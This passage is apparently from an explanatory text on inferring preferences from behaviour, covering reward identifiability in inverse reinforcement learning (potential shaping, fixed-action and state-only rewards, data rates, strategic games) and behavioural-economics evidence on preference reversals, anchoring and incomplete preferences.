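Here γ is the discount factor, Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. Zero reward now predicts that Sam moves half the time, so it no longer fits every pattern of behaviour. As before, the noise level determines the unit of reward, and these formulas set that level to 1.

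Economists attribute the noise to passing influences on Sam's rewards that he sees and the observer doesn't. In the other tradition's model, Sam gets a bonus for choosing unpredictably. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions when their units match. As with Leo and his bus, an observer who uses either model will mistake systematic errors for preferences.

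### Potential shaping

Even with noisy choices, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For every step from a state s to a state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is *potential shaping*. If A has potential 0 and B has potential 10, Sam's rewards change as follows:

| What Sam does | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Stays in A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
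| Moves from A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stays in B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Moves from B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The changes work like a loan. When Sam moves to B he borrows 9, and a month later he owes 10. He can then repay the 10 by moving back, or pay 1 in interest and stay. If he moves back after a month, his total changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If he stays in B forever, he pays 1 every month from the next month on. Those payments are worth 9 at the time he moves, so his total again changes by 0.

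The same thing happens on every path from A, because each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next, so only the starting state's potential remains. If Sam starts in B, he loses 10 whatever he does. Shaping therefore never changes which plan is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement of this result that going round in a circle earns no shaping reward. Individual steps can earn a lot, but no plan can raise its total by looping.

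### Why shaping is the only ambiguity

If an observer knows the transition probabilities and a noisily optimal agent's discount factor and noise level, any two reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour differ only by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by showing that exactly one reward function fits the behaviour for each choice of state values.

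A short argument also shows that two reward functions giving the same choice probabilities differ only by shaping. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, so at each state the two sets of Q-values can differ only by an amount g(s) that is the same for every action. The values V(s) then differ by g(s) too. Since r(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus γ times the average V of the next state, the rewards differ by g(s) minus γ times the average of g over the next state, which is shaping with potential −g.

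Sam has four rewards, one for each action in each town, but his behaviour gives only two independent probabilities, so two numbers remain undetermined. One is harmless, because giving both towns the same potential just adds a constant to every reward. The other is the difference between the two potentials.

One reward function that always fits is r(s,a) = ln P(a in state s). Every V(s) is then ln 1 = 0, so the agent acts as if the future didn't matter. If the violinist practises on 80% of evenings, her reward is −0.22 for practising and −1.61 for not practising. This would mean that she prefers practising for its own sake, and we can't rule that out from her record of practice.

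### When the ambiguity matters

An observer who only wants to reproduce Sam's behaviour in the same towns can use any reward function that fits. The observer can also calculate how much better one plan is than another by Sam's own standards, because shaping changes the value of both by the same amount. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) does this using the logarithm of the choice probabilities in place of the reward.

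However, Sam's moves don't show whether he would be better off starting in A or in B, because the observer can freely choose the potential of each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this potential as credit that an agent loses by starting in that state.

The ambiguity also matters when the transition probabilities change. Suppose Sam doesn't care where he lives, so his true rewards are all zero and he moves half the time. The shaped rewards in the table fit this behaviour equally well. Then the railway to B closes, so whenever he tries to leave A, he stays there. With his true rewards, he still tries half the time. But an observer who inferred a reward of 9 for *choosing to move* from A would predict that he tries more than 99.9% of the time, because each attempt now earns him 9 without taking him to B, where negative rewards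 would have offset it.

If the observer had attached the 9 to *arriving* in B instead, the closure would have done no harm, because shaping of that kind leaves the best plan unchanged whatever the transition probabilities are. But while the trains were running, every attempt ended in an arrival, so Sam's behaviour couldn't show which version was right.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state, an approach that Magnac and Thesmar analysed in 2002. Suppose Mei is reading a story in two parts. Before each part, she either reads it or quits for good. She reads half the time at each point, and the observer assumes quitting has a reward of 0.

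The observer works backwards:

1. Before part two, Mei is equally likely to read or quit, so reading part two also has a reward of 0.
2. Reaching that point is worth V = ln(e⁰ + e⁰), or about 0.69, because she can then choose whichever option suits her on the day.
3. Before part one, reading must again have a long-run value of 0. The chance to continue contributes 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62, so part one itself must have a reward of −0.62.

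An observer who ignored the future would have missed that Mei finds part one a slight chore. When there are loops, as in Sam's case, the observer can't start from the end, but can solve a system of linear equations instead.

The inferred rewards depend on the assumed value of quitting. If quitting is worth 1 to Mei, because she has other things to do, the same behaviour implies rewards of 1 for part two and −0.52 for part one. Both sets of rewards predict the same response to a charge for part two, since the charge lowers the same reward by the same amount in each. But if the publisher cancels part two, the original rewards predict that she reads part one 35% of the time, and the new ones predict 18%. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who found classes of predictions that, like the one about the charge, don't depend on the assumption.

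Lee and colleagues (2026) made this assumption about quitting in a study of real serialized fiction, where they used a neural network to estimate how each chapter's text affected readers' rewards. Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues concluded publishers would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the method by letting the observer fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, instead of fixing one action's reward.

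### Rewards that depend only on the state

The observer could instead assume that Sam's reward depends only on his current town. This assumption rules out the shaped rewards in the table, which give him 9 for leaving A and 0 for staying there.

Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for this assumption to identify the reward up to a constant when the result of each action is certain. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is identified if and only if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Sam can reach both towns from A, so his reward is identified. The condition fails for a nurse who always alternates between day and night shifts but can choose her ward. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every day shift and subtracting 10 from the reward of every night shift would never change her choices.

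Behaviour can refute the assumption that reward depends on the state alone, because most patterns of choice don't fit any such reward. The assumption is also often implausible for people, since moving house is costly wherever one ends up. It suits some robots better. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A method that imitated earlier behaviour failed completely, but the robot could learn to crawl using a reward they had inferred, which was designed to carry over to new conditions.

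### A second environment

If the observer can watch Sam after the railway closes, they can tell whether choosing to move has a reward of 9. If he still tries to leave A only half the time, the reward is not 9. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments identifies the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this condition in terms of potentials. Identification fails if shaping the true reward function with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward function, and that function differs from the true one by more than a constant.

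A second discount factor can work too. Suppose Sam's sister has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. The loan that was neutral for Sam adds 9 − 1 = 8 to her total if she moves to B and stays there. If the shaped rewards were correct, she would leave A far more often than he does. In this example, watching both of them is enough to identify their rewards up to a constant, but the observer has to know both discount factors and know that the siblings have the same rewards. Cao and colleagues add that if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

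A known end date can also replace the second environment. In Sam's last month there is no later month in which to repay the loan, so his choices show directly how he ranks moving and staying. His choices in the previous month reveal how much better it is to enter the last month in B than in A. If his rewards don't change over time, the observer can identify them up to a constant from his choices in those two months. Kim and colleagues (2021) proved a result of this kind for actions whose results are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended it to actions whose results are uncertain.

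### Simple rewards

If the rewards can change over time, the same ambiguity arises at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by looking for simple explanations. One of their methods finds the reward function that changes the fewest times. It starts at the end of the record, finds the longest final stretch that a constant reward function can explain, then repeats this on the period before it. They prove that this method gives the fewest possible changes and runs quickly.

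Their other method assumes that the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance from a goal, with weights that can vary. It looks for the smallest number of features that fits the observed actions, which means minimizing the rank of a matrix. With either method, the simplest reward function is the agent's own only if the agent's tastes are that simple. If Sam's preferences had changed every month in a way that happened to fit one constant reward function, the first method would detect no change.

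### How much data is needed

The identification theorems assume that the observer knows the exact probability of each action. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly estimates improve with more data when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Even the best reward of this form may leave a gap between predicted and actual behaviour. They prove that the additional gap from estimating the reward from n recorded sequences of actions shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning were of the order of 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a tenth now takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

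The squared error in the estimated weights also shrinks as 1/n, and when actions have deterministic results and the model is correct, no method can do much better. But this error measure gives no weight to differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour, so an observer can have a very small error by this measure and still know nothing about Sam's potentials.

Van der Laan and colleagues study how to attach valid confidence intervals to predictions without assuming a simple formula for the reward. They estimate the choice probabilities with flexible machine-learning methods, then correct for the bias this introduces. Under their assumptions, the error in estimates of quantities such as the value of a new policy shrinks as 1/√n.

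### Beliefs about consequences

So far the observer has known what Sam believes about the results of his actions. If Sam's beliefs are also unknown, the observer has to infer four rewards, four probabilities of ending up in B, and a discount factor from only two choice probabilities. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*: people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from the record. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that the discount factor can also be identified under that assumption, with some restrictions on rewards.

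Researchers can also do the reverse and infer beliefs from a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) of professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, though few other activities have such an obvious reward. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, researchers can then infer from the serves how the players think each direction affects their chances of winning.

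### Games

When the consequences of an action depend on what someone else does, watching the same situation for longer may not help. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger and a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the north of a park half the time and the south the other half. These are two possible poachers' rewards for going north, where going south is always worth 0:

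| | Ranger in the north | Ranger in the south | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeterred poacher | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious poacher | −2 | 6 | 2 |

The two poachers go north equally often, so no amount of data from this patrol can distinguish them. But if the ranger starts patrolling only the north, the undeterred poacher will keep going there and the cautious one will mostly go south. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who has watched responses to only one strategy cannot reliably choose a good new strategy, even with unlimited data.

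They propose that the leader vary its patrols to learn as much as possible about the follower's rewards. After K rounds, the leader's shortfall from the best possible strategy is at most of the order of 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest games. The leader needs to learn only the parts of the follower's reward function that affect which strategy is best.

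## Whether there is a settled preference to be found

All the methods so far assume that an agent has a preference before anyone offers her a choice. But many psychologists think people often work out what they want only when asked, so the form of the question affects the answer, as it seems to in the decoy effect. Some philosophers argue that people don't rank some options against each other. If either group is right, a utility function can fit an agent's choices without describing a preference she had before she made them.

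### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Suppose someone can play one of these bets:

- **The safer bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets like these and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but most students didn't. A later experiment, with 14 students and real payouts, had similar results:

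| Chose | Priced higher | Imaginary bets | Real bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | Safer bet | 8.5% | 25.0% |
| Safer bet | Long shot | 42.5% | 32.1% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Long shot | Long shot | 45.9% | 38.1% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated these preferences as just as strong as the ones that matched their later prices, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

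Random errors can't explain the pattern either. Suppose each student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and misreports her preference at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to fit the first experiment, but it can never exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is 1/2, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other. We could fit the data by assuming that people overprice long shots more often than safer bets, but that would be a systematic bias.

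Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but the relative size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. The possible losses strongly affected choices but had no effect on which bet people priced higher.

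In the experiment with real payouts, the students made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who chose a safer bet over a long shot all three times, but priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

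These answers leave him open to a money pump. If he buys the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safer bet he says he prefers, and sells that for 400, he has lost 150 points and holds neither bet. The experimenters tried to talk eleven students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that their answers showed how they felt.

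To encourage honest prices, the experimenters drew a random offer, and the student sold the bet at that offer if it was at least as high as the price he had named. Otherwise he played the bet. His price affected only whether he sold, not how much he received for the sale, so he had no reason to exaggerate. In 1987, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out that this reasoning can fail for someone who violates the independence axiom. The procedure turns each bet into part of a larger gamble, so he may do better by naming a price that differs from what the bet is worth to him. Some reversals could therefore come from a stable ranking that doesn't fit expected utility. But this can't explain the reversals in the first experiment, which had no random offers.

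The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe their experiments as an attempt to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. People still reversed their preferences, and paying them for their decisions made reversals more common. Grether and Plott concede that, taken at face value, the data suggest that no optimization principle underlies even the simplest choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

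A utility function based on the students' prices, taken as certainty equivalents, will usually rank the long shot higher, while one fitted to their choices will often rank the safer bet higher. Each function may fit its own data well and predict further answers of the same kind. More data of either kind won't make the two functions agree, and nothing in the data shows which one, if either, describes what the students want.

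### Prices that start from an accident

The students who reversed gave inconsistent answers, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that even perfectly consistent answers may not reveal a preference that existed before the experiment.

They showed 55 business students six products. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price in dollars and said whether she would buy each product at that price. She then stated the most she would pay for it. The students knew they might really have to buy one of the products. These are the average amounts they offered:

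| Product | Students with the lowest fifth of digits | Students with the highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

The digits roughly tripled the prices but did not change their order. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one.

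Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. Her preferences don't determine whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, but she has to answer, and for whatever reason she says yes. To be consistent with that answer, she must also be willing to pay $25 for the rare wine, and she should name a higher price for it than for the average one. If she remembers her answers and sticks to them, she will never violate transitivity. An observer could find that her choices have a perfect CCEI and fit a utility function to them, but different digits would have led to a different function.

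The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price to remember. The students heard a sample first, so they knew exactly what they were pricing. In one experiment, 90 students said how much they would need to be paid to hear the noise for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Some priced the shortest noise first and others the longest:

| Length of noise | Shortest first | Longest first |
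|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups sensibly asked for more money to hear a longer noise. But their first prices were fairly close, even though one group's first noise was six times as long as the other's. Each group then adjusted from its first price, so their prices for the same 300-second noise differed by almost $2.

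The same students ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. Their social security numbers had affected the prices they asked, but did not affect where they ranked the noise. So the students may have had a settled ranking of the experiences but no settled rate for exchanging them for money. In that case, an observer could safely infer which of two annoyances they would rather avoid, but not how much they would pay to avoid one.

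People may sometimes lack even a ranking. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people did not already have a sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

### How robust the anchors are

Later experiments found much smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Maniadis, Levine and Fudenberg, 2012) found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *One swallow doesn't make a summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) used its own replication attempt to argue for caution about first findings in general. But *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones and that it was a mistake to call them a failure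 to replicate.

In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2019) had 316 participants each generate a price by rolling a ten-sided die twice, so that nobody could mistake the anchor for information. A 6 and a 4, for example, meant €6.40. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at their price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those in the top fifth of die rolls asked only 7% more than those in the bottom fifth, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the original experiment, people in the top fifth of digits offered more than three times as much for wine as people in the bottom fifth.

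Ioannidis and colleagues also compared 83 results from 19 studies. Anchors had a sizable effect when they were informative or people could have thought they were, and none when people could see that they were random. Social security numbers are among the anchors that people could have thought were informative, because about a third of the participants in an earlier experiment said they had thought so. If people treat an anchor as a clue to what the wine is worth, it changes their beliefs, but their preferences may still be stable.

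This is a good explanation of the wine prices, but the evidence for it is thinner than it looks from the total of 83 results. Only five of them used a visibly random anchor, and all five come from two papers, one of which is by Ioannidis and colleagues themselves. The explanation also doesn't account for the disagreement over the 300-second noise. The two groups priced the same three noises in different orders, and it is hard to see what they could have learned from the order about a noise they had already heard.

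### Whether practice uncovers preferences

The economist Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. On this view, people have stable preferences, but their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and confused. With practice, feedback and something at stake, they discover what they want, and their choices come to reflect it. If so, the price a laboratory subject puts on her first gamble would be a poor guide to how an experienced buyer chooses in a market.

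Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested how incentives, repetition and feedback affect people's choices and valuations, both inside and outside markets. According to Collins and James (2015), they made reversals less common, which earlier variations on the experiment had not done.

This supports Plott's prediction that people become more consistent. But it doesn't show that their prices and choices have settled on a preference they had all along, because people could also become consistent by adjusting their answers to fit one another or by copying the market price. An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving different groups different starting points. The groups should end up with similar prices if practice uncovers existing preferences, but each may settle on its own price if practice creates them.

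Ariely and colleagues ran a test like this with 53 students, in groups of six to eight. Before a series of nine auctions, half the groups considered whether they would hear the noise for 10 cents, and the other half for a dollar. In each auction, the three students who bid lowest heard the noise and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. The groups that started from a dollar earned an average of 59 cents per noise and the others 8 cents, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds. But within seven of the eight groups the bids moved closer together, so what the students learned from one another depended on their group.

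Trading had a similar effect on the wine owners in the dice experiment. Their first asking prices were, on average, €2.06 from their group's average. After two rounds of trading the gap was €1.64, and low prices had risen and high prices had fallen. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that this may be rational, since other people's offers are evidence about what the wine costs in a shop.

Plott could reply that nine auctions of an unpleasant noise give people little practice compared with buying coffee every morning. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, say that most researchers take a middle position, on which people construct preferences for things that are new to them. On that view, a utility function fitted to someone's hundredth purchase of coffee is more trustworthy than one fitted to her first offer for a keyboard. Her taste for coffee may also have begun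 by accident, but a preference can be stable and useful for prediction whatever its origin.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Nora has offers of a job as a lawyer and a job as a teacher, and cannot say that either is better. An economist would usually call her indifferent. The small-improvement argument aims to show that she may not be:

1. Nora does not prefer the law job to the teaching job.
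2. She does not prefer the teaching job to the law job.
3. She prefers the law job with a $1,000 bonus to the law job without it.
4. She does not prefer the law job with the bonus to the teaching job.
5. If she were indifferent between the original jobs, she would prefer anything better than the law job to the teaching job.

If she were indifferent between the law job and the teaching job, then by the third and fifth premises she would prefer the law job with the bonus to the teaching job. But by the fourth premise, she doesn't. She therefore isn't indifferent, and since she doesn't prefer either job to the other, her preferences are incomplete.

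One can reject the fifth premise, a form of transitivity that can fail for the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar. Perhaps Nora can compare the jobs only roughly, and $1,000 is too small to affect her comparison when everything else about them differs. This reply is weaker if she still can't decide when the bonus is $10,000.

Another reply is that Nora does prefer one of the jobs but doesn't yet know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which preferences can be incomplete. If Nora would always reach the same answer after enough reflection, she only lacks self-knowledge, and an observer who waits can discover her preference. If she could reasonably reach either answer, her decision will create a new preference. Or she may be unable to reach an answer however long she thinks, as someone may be when asked whether the destruction of the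 pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

Incomplete preferences don't stop an observer from using utility functions, but one function is no longer enough. Suppose Nora cares about both money and meaning and has no fixed way to trade them off. Each job then gets two numbers:

| Job | Utility if only money matters | Utility if only meaning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 2 |
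| Law with bonus | 7 | 2 |
| Teaching | 3 | 5 |

We can say that Nora prefers one job to another if the first scores at least as high in both columns and higher in one. The law job is then better with the bonus than without it, but neither version is better or worse than teaching.

Under partial identification, the observer also ends up with a set of utility functions, but only because they haven't seen enough choices to find the agent's one ranking. If Nora's preferences are incomplete, the set is the right answer, and an observer who keeps collecting data until only one function remains will attribute to her a complete ranking she doesn't have.

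### Observing indecision

If Nora has to take one of the jobs, a complete ranking will fit whichever one she takes. If she gets the same offers again and takes the other job, indifference will fit both choices. An observer who sees only what she takes from the original pair therefore can't tell whether she is indifferent or unable to compare the jobs.

Adding the bonus may produce a contradiction. Suppose Nora chooses the teaching job over the law job with the bonus, but on another occasion chooses the law job without the bonus over the teaching job. If she also prefers the bonus to no bonus, her choices form a cycle. The observer still can't tell whether she was unable to compare the jobs, changed her mind or made a mistake. Nora can also hide the problem by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Her choices will then be consistent, but only because of the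 order of the offers.

In 2006, the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed how to distinguish indifference from indecision when the observer knows every option an agent would accept from each menu. Suppose Nora would accept either of the two original jobs. From a menu of all three jobs, she would accept teaching or the law job with the bonus, but not the law job without it. Her choices satisfy property alpha but violate property beta, because teaching and the law job without the bonus were both acceptable from the smaller menu and only teaching remains acceptable from the larger one. An indifferent agent would satisfy both properties, so the violation of beta shows that Nora can't compare teaching with law. Eliaz and Ok replace the usual consistency axiom with a weaker one that allows such choices.

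Observers rarely have such data, so experimenters have tried giving people a way to avoid choosing. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between lotteries, and concluded in 2006 that preferences were significantly incomplete. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option would leave her equally well off. But someone with complete preferences might pay if she expected to learn something useful before choosing.

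Another approach is to let people leave the choice to chance. Suppose the observer raises the salary of the law job in steps and asks Nora each time whether she wants law, teaching or a coin toss. If her preferences are complete, there should be at most one salary at which she is indifferent and willing to let the coin decide. If she can't compare the jobs, she may choose the coin across a wide range of salaries. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl used this idea in 2019 with bets with known and unknown odds, and many of their participants repeatedly chose to randomize. But some people may simply like randomizing, perhaps because it spares them from regretting a decision.

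Forcing people to choose may also make them look less rational than they are. In experiments with real goods, published in 2022 by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could pay a little to defer a decision generally made more consistent choices than people who had to choose every time. Some violations of the axioms may therefore occur because experimenters make people choose when they have no preference.

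### What the word "preference" refers to

These disputes assume that a preference is something in the agent that her choices might not reveal. Samuelson's early programme excluded this possibility by defining preferences by choices. On a behaviourist view like this, saying that Nora prefers teaching describes a pattern in her choices.

The best-known modern defence of this approach is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 argument for what they called mindless economics. Dekel and Lipman's *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (2009) reports their view that economists should judge a model by how well it explains economic phenomena, which do not include brain scans. On this view, finding that nobody calculates expected utilities in their head does not refute expected utility theory, because the theory does not describe mental processes.

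Hausman defends the view that preferences are mental states. For him, a preference is an overall comparison of two options, based on everything the agent thinks relevant, and it leads to choices only together with beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Juliet is alive and he could have lived with her, but it would be absurd to conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. A preference that leads to different choices when beliefs change can't simply be a pattern of choices.

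Franz Dietrich and Christian List reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by comparing economics with other sciences. Physicists believe electrons exist because their best theories need them, although nobody can see one. If the best theories of behaviour need preferences and beliefs, economists have the same reason to think that these exist. Choices are then evidence about preferences but don't define them, so other kinds of evidence can count too.

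In 2021, the philosopher Johanna Thoma defended revealed preference theory while conceding part of Hausman's argument. She accepts that an economist needs to know something about Romeo's beliefs to describe his options correctly, since he thinks he is choosing between death and life without Juliet. But she argues that this only requires limited mentalism about the options. Once the economist has described them, the preference itself can still be a pattern in Romeo's choices. Behaviourists probably have to concede this much anyway, because Sen showed with his dinner guest example that an observer can't judge whether choices are consistent without looking beyond the choices themselves.

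### Summary or discovery

The disagreement matters most when an observer wants to predict choices in new circumstances. In an example from Dekel and Lipman, someone buys house insurance. We could say that he likes insurance policies, or that he dislikes risk. Both explanations fit the purchase, but only the second helps us predict how he will invest his savings. We may trust that prediction more if we find it plausible that he thinks about risk. Dekel and Lipman therefore argue that the story behind a model matters even if it isn't literally true, and that economists may reasonably choose a model with a plausible story over one that fits past choices slightly better.

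They would also use evidence other than choices. Suppose a model assumes that shoppers rely on a particular line of a product description, but a camera shows that they never look at it. An economist with enough purchase data would discover that the line makes no difference, but eye movements can reveal the problem sooner when data are limited. Gul and Pesendorfer object that it is unreasonable to require a model of choices to explain such data as well. Dekel and Lipman agree, but think a model that explains both deserves more trust.

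Dekel and Lipman only partly side with the mentalists, however. Nadia's bets on the weather fitted two explanations: money was worth the same to her in any weather, or she needed it more in the rain. Dekel and Lipman imagine a psychologist who could measure utility directly and showed that an explanation of the second kind was true. They would still use the first, because the standard results about risk aversion work when the value of money doesn't depend on the state (here, the weather).

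That is reasonable as long as both explanations make the same predictions, but their predictions differ once Nadia hears a forecast she fully trusts. An economist who had chosen the more convenient explanation could then make the wrong prediction, and the psychologist's measurement would have prevented the mistake.

A utility function that summarizes past choices can be enough to predict more choices of the same kind, whatever a preference is. But an observer needs some reason to think the same process will produce the new choices before expecting the function to hold when the wording, the prices or the agent's beliefs change. A settled preference would be such a reason, and so would a habit or a simple rule, as long as the new circumstances don't disrupt it.

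An observer who wants to help someone needs more than accurate predictions. Suppose a student with high digits says she would pay $56 for the keyboard, and all her later choices are consistent with that price. Her utility function then ranks the keyboard above $40. But if lower digits would have led her to offer $16, and her later choices would have been just as consistent, the observer has no good reason to think that swapping her $40 for a keyboard would make her better off.
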